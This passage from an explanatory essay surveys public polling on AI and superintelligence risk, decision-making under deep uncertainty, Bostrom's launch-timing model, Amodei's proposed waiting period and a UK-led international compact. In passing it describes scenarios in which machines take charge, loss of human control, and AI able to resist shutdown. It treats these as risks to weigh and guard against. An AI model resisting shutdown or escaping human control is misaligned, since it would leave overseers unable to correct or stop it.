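| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | Blaze Media |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Blaze Media |

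These figures are compatible, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. "High risk" is also vague. Most people would call a 5% chance of a plane crashing a high risk, so someone who sees a high risk of extinction might agree with the AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%.

Fear of extinction doesn't seem to influence many votes. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. Some people may also feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he thinks of the film "Terminator" and that there is nothing he "can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

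In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### Polls on superintelligence itself

The most detailed survey of views on superintelligence is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation co-founded by Max Tegmark, commissioned the survey and published its own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Three days later the institute released an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

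Participants first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. They also read that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

When asked next about dates, 49% of participants expected superhuman AI within five years, so by autumn 2030. The Future of Life Institute calls this "still quite soon", while Bryson Gillette calls the expected timeline "much longer" than the one for expert-level AI, which 49% expected within two years. Both descriptions are fair. But participants had just read that progress could be very fast, so some may have been repeating that.

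Asked what should happen, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should (30% chose "never"). Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Still, 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Wording mattered here too, as 83% thought "curing diseases" was a good reason to build expert-level AI, but only 58% thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to build superhuman AI.

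Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI worry more about it. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz partly tested knowledge of AI's worrying abilities, such as deceiving humans, so people who already feared AI may have scored better. Those who said they had advanced knowledge or used AI daily were more open to unrestricted development.

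A year later, in late September 2026, the same firm polled 1,000 registered voters and published the results under its own name. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The question asked about companies, so the 58% may include people who would accept a superintelligence built by a public body.

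Other groups that want limits on AI have paid for polls on superintelligence. In 2023 a think tank, the AI Policy Institute, commissioned YouGov to question 1,118 Americans, and 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. This September the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator exists. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers only systems that can both surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down, and such systems are harder to support than ones that only surpass human thinking.

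Majorities of 58% to 68% in four polls with different wording suggest that most Americans are wary of superintelligence. The polls can't show whether opposition has grown since 2023, because each defined superintelligence and asked about it differently.

### What goes into an answer

Many people have no opinion on a subject until a pollster asks. In an experiment in the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Polls about superintelligence could likewise record views that people formed in a few seconds.

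People's opinions about AI are fairly stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned the same 1,241 people in the spring and again in the summer. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 means that people kept the same positions relative to one another and 0 means that the first answer doesn't help predict the second. Their answers about how often they used AI, a fact about their own behaviour, were about as stable, with a correlation of 0.66. Some people changed their minds about AI's effect, but the national share expecting a negative one hardly moved, from 42% in the spring to 39% in the summer.

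Asking people about "AI" differs from asking them about superintelligence. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. So the 16% who expect AI to be good for society over 20 years may mostly be giving their view of chatbots. Now that the government calls all AI "Super Intelligence", pollsters who use that phrase without a definition could have the same problem.

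The list of possible answers matters as much as the question:

| Answers on offer | Good for society | Bad for society |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, with almost nobody undecided (The Pulse of NH) | 42% | 57% |
| Positive, negative, equally both, or not sure (Gottfried and colleagues) | 16% | 40% |
| Positive or negative, with half unsure or not answering (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*) | 11% | 39% |

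Support for stopping AI also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% chose slowing down. When Politico asked whether to pause or carry on, 48% chose a pause. The Future of Life Institute reports 64% support for an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe, but its participants could support several policies at once. Among those who said they worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from a September poll that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, which fits most of these results.

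Polls find similar majorities saying AI is moving too fast, even when the wording differs. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and this autumn 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% in March among 6,594 people. Some of that 57% aren't pessimists, since 41% of the same sample were pessimistic about AI's future and 44% were optimistic.

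The margin of error that pollsters publish covers none of these differences. It measures only the luck of the draw in choosing people:

margin of error ≈ 98 × √(design effect / number of people) percentage points

Pollsters count some answers more than others to match the population, and the design effect accounts for the uncertainty this adds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll, with 1,320 people and a design effect of 1.67, has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The share calling AI good for society differs by 31 points between the polls in the table, mostly because the polls offered different answer choices.

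People's answers to questions about AI can also reflect their general mood rather than their views on AI. In 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the White House, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026 the share had risen to 74% among Democrats and fallen to 61% among Republicans, apparently because many people were judging the president. Similarly, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) found that opinions of the chatbot Grok depended mostly on what people thought of its owner, Elon Musk.

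Distrust of AI companies is even more widespread. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. People who expect superintelligence to go badly may believe that nobody could control it, or only that these leaders would misuse it. Those beliefs call for different policies, but few polls distinguish between them.

How much people use AI doesn't fully explain their attitudes either. In the Annenberg summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country and 29% expected it to be bad, compared with 9% and 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do and are also more pessimistic about them. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes became less favorable this year after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

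### Outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried about AI in the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was about 50% in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of participants in China and 39% in the United States agreed that products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos questioned people online, and its Chinese participants were richer, better educated and more likely to live in cities than the Chinese population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. The survey was about AI in general, but it suggests that polls of Americans are a poor guide to how the rest of the world would react to superintelligence.

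### When people hear arguments or talk it over

Some researchers let people answer in their own words, or give them information and time to discuss it. In March and April 2026, Slingshot Strategies played recorded questions to 1,087 adults and recorded their spoken replies. The largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed". Most disliked the idea of AI in war when asked about it in the abstract. After hearing that the American military said it had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality supported that use. This example seems to have moved opinion towards AI, but it relied on the military's own account of its success, and nobody was asked the same question before and after hearing it.

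Written comments can make the public seem more hostile to AI than multiple-choice answers do. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that dozens of voters added negative remarks about AI and very few added positive ones. Its researchers concluded that many Americans hate AI with a passion that multiple-choice answers miss. But people with strong feelings are more likely to write comments, so the comments may exaggerate the public's anger.

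For *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, more than 1,000 Americans wrote statements about AI and voted on one another's. They cast 87,317 votes on about 150 statements from the organisers and about 1,000 of their own. Unlike an ordinary poll, this method lets the public choose the subjects, but people vote alone and don't have to answer anyone's objections.

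Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes deliberative polls, in which organisers choose citizens at random, ask for their views on a list of proposals, have them discuss the proposals in a structured way, and then ask again. Jim Fishkin of Stanford developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have used it more than 150 times in 50 countries.

Discussion can change people's views a great deal. At a 2019 event on American politics, the share of Republicans who wanted to send undocumented immigrants home fell from 79% to 40%. People had argued about immigration for years, so views on superintelligence, which most people have hardly discussed, might move further.

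*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a deliberative poll on AI that Fishkin's colleagues held in October 2025. Participants from across the United States (202 people) and from Colorado (52) discussed the rules in Colorado's AI law for software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Another 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans answered the same questions without deliberating. Comparing the groups shows whether people changed their minds because of the discussion or because of the news. The event covered today's decision-making software, so it can't show how people would judge superintelligence after a weekend of discussion.

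AI may itself change people's minds. In a recent experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading AI models, and their views moved in broadly the same direction as those of people who had taken part in deliberative polls on the same proposals. This is reassuring about today's models on ordinary policy, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might have a stake in the answer and be far more persuasive.

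Experiments in which people only read about the dangers of AI, such as the one by Hou and colleagues, have found smaller and more specific effects. According to Vox, the AI Policy Institute worded the argument that America must build AI before China in five different ways in the 2023 YouGov poll, and most people rejected every version.

Citizens' assemblies go further than polls because their members write recommendations. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and brought about 450 of them together online to discuss advertisements that used AI-made fakes of famous people. More than 85% supported the resulting proposals, and parliament passed a law on online fraud that summer. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) interviews Tang about using such assemblies more widely.

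In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Landemore (2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Unlike most poll respondents, its members would have time to ask questions before answering. But they would also depend on whoever wrote their briefing. An account of superintelligence that described only cured diseases, or only extinction, could influence them just as a pollster's definition does.

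## How can citizens and policymakers choose without a clear picture?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but none of them can know what would follow if it did. Some philosophers think every action raises the same problem, because its effects spread for centuries and nobody can add them up.

### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman turned this into an argument against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection* describes a doctor who saves a patient who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The doctor seems to have done the right thing, yet if she had failed, tens of millions of people might have lived.

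MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out the argument that nobody can trace the effects of actions that change who will be born, because each new person goes on to have effects of their own. These actions include many of the most important moral choices and a great many trivial ones, since delaying a couple by five minutes can change which child they conceive. On this argument, we can foresee only a tiny fraction of the consequences, so anyone who judges actions by their consequences has almost nothing to go on.

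The usual reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. The patient's descendants might include a Hitler, but they might as easily include the person who stops one. Suppose saving the patient is worth 1, and the unknown effects are equally likely to be worth plus or minus a million. The expected value of saving the patient is then:

0.5 × (1 + 1,000,000) + 0.5 × (1 − 1,000,000) = 1

So the doctor should save the patient. *Consequentialism and cluelessness* defends this reasoning and adds that whether consequences matter is a separate question from whether we can track them. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can prove that unknown effects cancel, but argues that even people who think only of themselves have to assume they do, so anyone who rejects the assumption has to give up practical reasoning altogether.

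In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves calls cases like the doctor's "simple" and accepts the cancelling reply for them. She thinks "complex" cases are harder, because we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects will be better than another's, other reasons to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bednets, which protect children from malaria. The children who survive also change the size of future populations. There are serious arguments both that this is good in the long run and that it is bad, and we can't assume that they balance.

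Whether to slow AI down is a complex case too. Extra time might let researchers make the machines safe, or it might hand the lead to a government that would misuse them. Greaves explores the idea that someone with evidence like this should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If Ann thinks the chance that a slowdown would improve the long-run future is anywhere from 40% to 70%, the low end of her range favors opposing it and the high end favors supporting it. Some people reply that she should act on the average, 55%, but she has no better evidence for 55% than for 45%.

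Ann can still try to narrow the range. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* argues that if an hour or a decade of study would change your estimate of something very important, you should study it, and that people wrongly prefer to study smaller questions because they are easier. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* similarly argues that it would be strange if even learning were no better justified than acting at random, though it acknowledges that new information sometimes widens the range.

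Cluelessness concerns the total consequences of an action, for everybody and for all time. It hardly affects Nora and Paul's choice of mortgage, which they are making for themselves and their son over 25 years. It doesn't affect Nora's choice of an AI tutor either, since she has no reason to think one brand would be better for the distant future. It matters most for a few public decisions, such as whether to build superintelligence.

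### Running a plan through many futures

Even over 25 years, people disagree about AI too much for ordinary planning. Analysts use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which the parties can't agree on how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good they would be. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, proposed a way to decide in such situations:

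1. List the options.
2. Use a computer model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, varying everything that people disagree about.
3. Find the futures in which an option fails, and work out what they have in common.
4. Change the option to cope with those futures, and run it again.

Lempert and his colleagues looked for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in many futures, though it may be the best in none, whereas planners usually predict one future and choose the best plan for it. RAND researchers later tried the robust approach with a water agency in southern California. The agency's long-term plan did badly in about a quarter of several hundred futures, mostly those in which the region became drier, less rain soaked into the ground and less water came from elsewhere. Knowing this, the agency's managers could watch for those conditions.

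The best-known alternative is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An insurer that sells a million policies does well this way, because its good and bad luck even out. The method also uses what people know about probabilities. Someone who prepares equally for a likely future and a very unlikely one ignores that information.

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, but the worried people and sceptics whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together still differed more than a hundredfold on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A government could reach opposite conclusions depending on which group's estimate it used. It also can't count on good and bad outcomes averaging out, because superintelligence would arrive only once. People who disagree about the probabilities might still agree on a robust option, meaning one that works acceptably well across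 many possible futures.

The weak point of RAND's method, when applied to superintelligence, is the computer model. Nobody can model a society that contains a superintelligence as well as engineers can model water moving through a valley. A plan can succeed in thousands of simulated futures and still fail in one that the programmers never thought of.

### A regret table

Nora and Paul's four scenarios are a small example. In the Dividend, people control the machines and share the gains. In the Gatehouse, a few owners get the gains. In the Landlord, the machines are in charge and generous. In the Margin, the machines are in charge and have little use for people.

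Suppose in 2027 the government can press ahead with AI, slow it down, or allow it to continue while building safety nets and requiring outside tests. The table shows the family's quality of life in 2040, from 0 to 100, under each choice, depending on which future the world was heading for when the government chose. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Dividend | Gatehouse | Landlord | Margin |
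|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | 95 | 35 | 70 | 5 |
| Slow down | 70 | 40 | 55 | 35 |
| Safety nets and outside tests | 85 | 60 | 65 | 25 |

Regret is how much better the family could have done in that future:

regret = payoff of the best option in that future − payoff of the option chosen

In the Gatehouse, for example, the best option is worth 60 and pressing ahead is worth 35, so the regret of pressing ahead is 25.

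| Option | Dividend | Gatehouse | Landlord | Margin | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | 0 | 25 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Slow down | 25 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Safety nets and outside tests | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A family that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose the safety nets and tests. That option is the best in only one future, but it is never far behind. It also has the highest expected value if all four futures are equally likely, at 58.75 against 51.25 for pressing ahead and 50 for slowing down. But pressing ahead has the highest expected value for an optimist who gives the Dividend more than a 57% chance and divides the rest equally among the other three futures.

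If a slowdown gave researchers enough time to solve most of the control problem, slowing down might be worth 60 in the Margin instead of 35. The regret of the safety nets in that future would then rise to 35, and slowing down now would have the smallest worst-case regret, at 25. The answer switches once the value of slowing down in the Margin passes 50. Adding a column for extinction, with a slowdown as the only option that prevents it, would also switch the answer to slowing down. The family can't settle the matter by arithmetic, but they now know to study how much extra time would improve safety.

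When people compare regrets, an option they reject can change their choice between the others. For example, if we add a permanent ban to the original numbers, worth 55 in the Margin and 30 everywhere else, its largest regret is 65, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But the ban raises the best result in the Margin to 55, which raises the largest regret of the safety nets to 30, and the family now chooses slowing down instead. Expected values don't have this flaw, because each one depends only on its own row.

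### Keeping options open, and what it costs

People can sometimes avoid committing to one forecast by making a choice they can change later. Suppose a town can hand its buses to an AI company for 20 years and save $2 million a year, or sign three-year contracts and save $1.5 million a year. Under either contract, there is a one-in-four chance that the service goes wrong and costs the town an extra $4 million a year instead. The long contract saves an average of $0.5 million a year. With short contracts, the town can go back to its old buses after three bad years, so it saves an average of nearly $1 million a year over the 20 years.

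Some choices about AI can't be undone. A company that publishes a powerful model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A government can lift a pause, though by then some people may have come to depend on it.

Waiting also carries risks. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids dying in surgery but may die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and ageing, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths.

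The paper starts with a deliberately simple comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching gives a longer life on average when:

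(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

In the go/no-go model, building superintelligence now is better than never building it if the probability of doom is below about 97%. The figure has understandably alarmed people. *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”* explains that 97% is the break-even point only for somebody limited to that choice. People can also wait a few years while researchers make superintelligence safer.

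When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. It is longest when safety work is slow but still achieves something. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so in many of his cases the best policy is to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

Much of this depends on the assumed gain of 1,400 years of life. The forum post *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* gives a rough method for weighing a delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everybody. A day's delay then gives 10 billion people a 10% chance of one more day of life, an expected gain of a billion days, or about 2.7 million years. But 170,000 people die during that day. If the machine has a 90% chance of working and would have given each of them 1,400 more years,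 the expected loss is about 214 million years, and waiting looks terrible. If it would have given them 20 more years, the loss is about 3 million years, and the gain and loss nearly balance. Neither calculation includes any safety gained during the day, which is the main reason to wait.

Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Anyone who cares about future generations has more reason to be careful, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Among the living, those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting. A politician who says "we" should hurry or hold back is therefore choosing between groups of voters.

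Using test results to decide when to launch would improve on any fixed delay. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance fails 10% of the time. The dangerous system would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, and the safer one about 73%. The same tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one, since a system with a 20% risk would pass all three about half the time. Tests help only if somebody is willing to delay the launch when the results are bad.

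### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law to slow AI without stopping it. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Companies would also have to meet safety standards before going further. The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend this period.

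Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It will wait 14 days as an experiment, and it has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

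At Bostrom's death rate, about 21 million people would die during a 126-day delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them from the day it arrived, which is very unlikely, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of everybody dying by a little over a quarter of a percentage point. The result of the regret table depended on the same question of whether four months of research would reduce the risk enough.

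Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last, and wants an immediate pause followed by a deal with China. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, and also undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

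ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* weakens that reason. Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If the American companies slowed down, the Chinese ones would probably slow down too, though perhaps by less.

Other critics doubt that anyone would enforce the rules well. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but worries that companies could write them to satisfy the law without changing what they do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, say nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model is, so dangerous work could be approved. It also quotes an X post by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praises the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support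 strong laws in practice. He points out that the only federal bill the company has backed did none of what the essay describes.

AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains from the other side that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company sets both the original date and the new one, although Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

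An advantage of the waiting period is that an agency could lengthen it if tests went badly. It would not change who gets the gains, so it would help Nora and Paul in the Margin but hardly at all in the Gatehouse.

### Resilience and the Manchester Compact

Kapoor and colleagues, who expect institutions to set the pace of change, want several kinds of defence, of which making models safe is only one. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they put most weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence today.

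Resilience is a good example of a robust choice. An office that can still pay pensions when its computers fail is useful whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign state or a machine, and it is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Britain had a reminder of the case for resilience in late November, when a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had helped the attackers.

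People who fear extinction think resilience addresses the wrong danger. Lifland's main goal is to stop anyone building existentially dangerous AI until researchers know how to make it safe, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe any defence would hold against a superintelligence. If they are right, stronger pension computers would help very little. Resilience also costs money every year, and voters seldom notice the disasters it prevents.

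On the day Amodei published his plan, Burnham proposed an international agreement, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign in Manchester-branded form during Britain's presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four things this "Manchester Compact" should secure:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
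- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could in principle cover the countries that matter most. Its first aim, keeping control of AI, is the hardest because governments can promise it but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

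Timing is also a problem, because the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long. The AI Futures Project currently estimates that AI may already be able to replace a leading company's programmers by that date. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts the plan with the views of Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without the United States, the compact would leave out the companies that build the strongest models.

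### Five questions to ask about any claim

Most people will never write a law about AI, but they hear claims about it every week. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, advises readers to examine the actual pathway to a predicted catastrophe and the assumptions behind any figure. That is good advice for hopeful predictions too. A reader can ask:

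1. Which unknown is the claim about: when superintelligence arrives, what it can do, or how people use it?
2. What mechanism leads from the machine to the change in somebody's life?
3. Who does the claim assume will own the machine, and who will control it?
4. What would show that it is wrong?
5. By when?

Readers can try them on Amodei's September claim, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". The subject is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

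The claim is mainly about what is possible, since "could" leaves open whether people will get the cures. It also depends on when very powerful AI arrives. Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, estimated 5 to 10 years for the advances in biology, counting from that arrival. In September he counted from now, which implies that such AI is here or nearly here.

That earlier essay also gives the mechanism, which is more frequent discoveries and shorter trials. A sceptic can accept that discoveries will become more frequent but doubt that trials will get shorter, and the answer may differ by disease.

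The claim that superintelligence will cure diseases leaves out who would own the cures. Drugs that cure more than 95% of hepatitis C infections have been on sale for over a decade, at first for more than $80,000 a course in the United States. In 2022 about 50 million people still had the virus, according to the World Health Organization. Some could not pay, and many did not know they were infected. A family that hears "cure" should ask about the price and who will test people for the disease. The claim also assumes that people will stay in control of the machines doing the research.

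As worded, the claim is almost impossible to prove wrong, because "could" remains true even if nobody finds the cures. A reader has to make it more specific, for example by predicting that by September 2036 there will be approved treatments that cure or prevent at least six of the ten diseases that kill the most people today. Amodei might want to adjust the list, but people could check whether that prediction came true.

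September 2030 is also a date to watch. If a new drug still needs six years of trials, any cure that arrives by September 2036 has to be in trials by then. If few promising candidates for heart disease, stroke or dementia are being tested in patients at that point, the claim can come true only if trials have become much shorter. Nora, whose mother-in-law is getting forgetful, could check on dementia trials that month.
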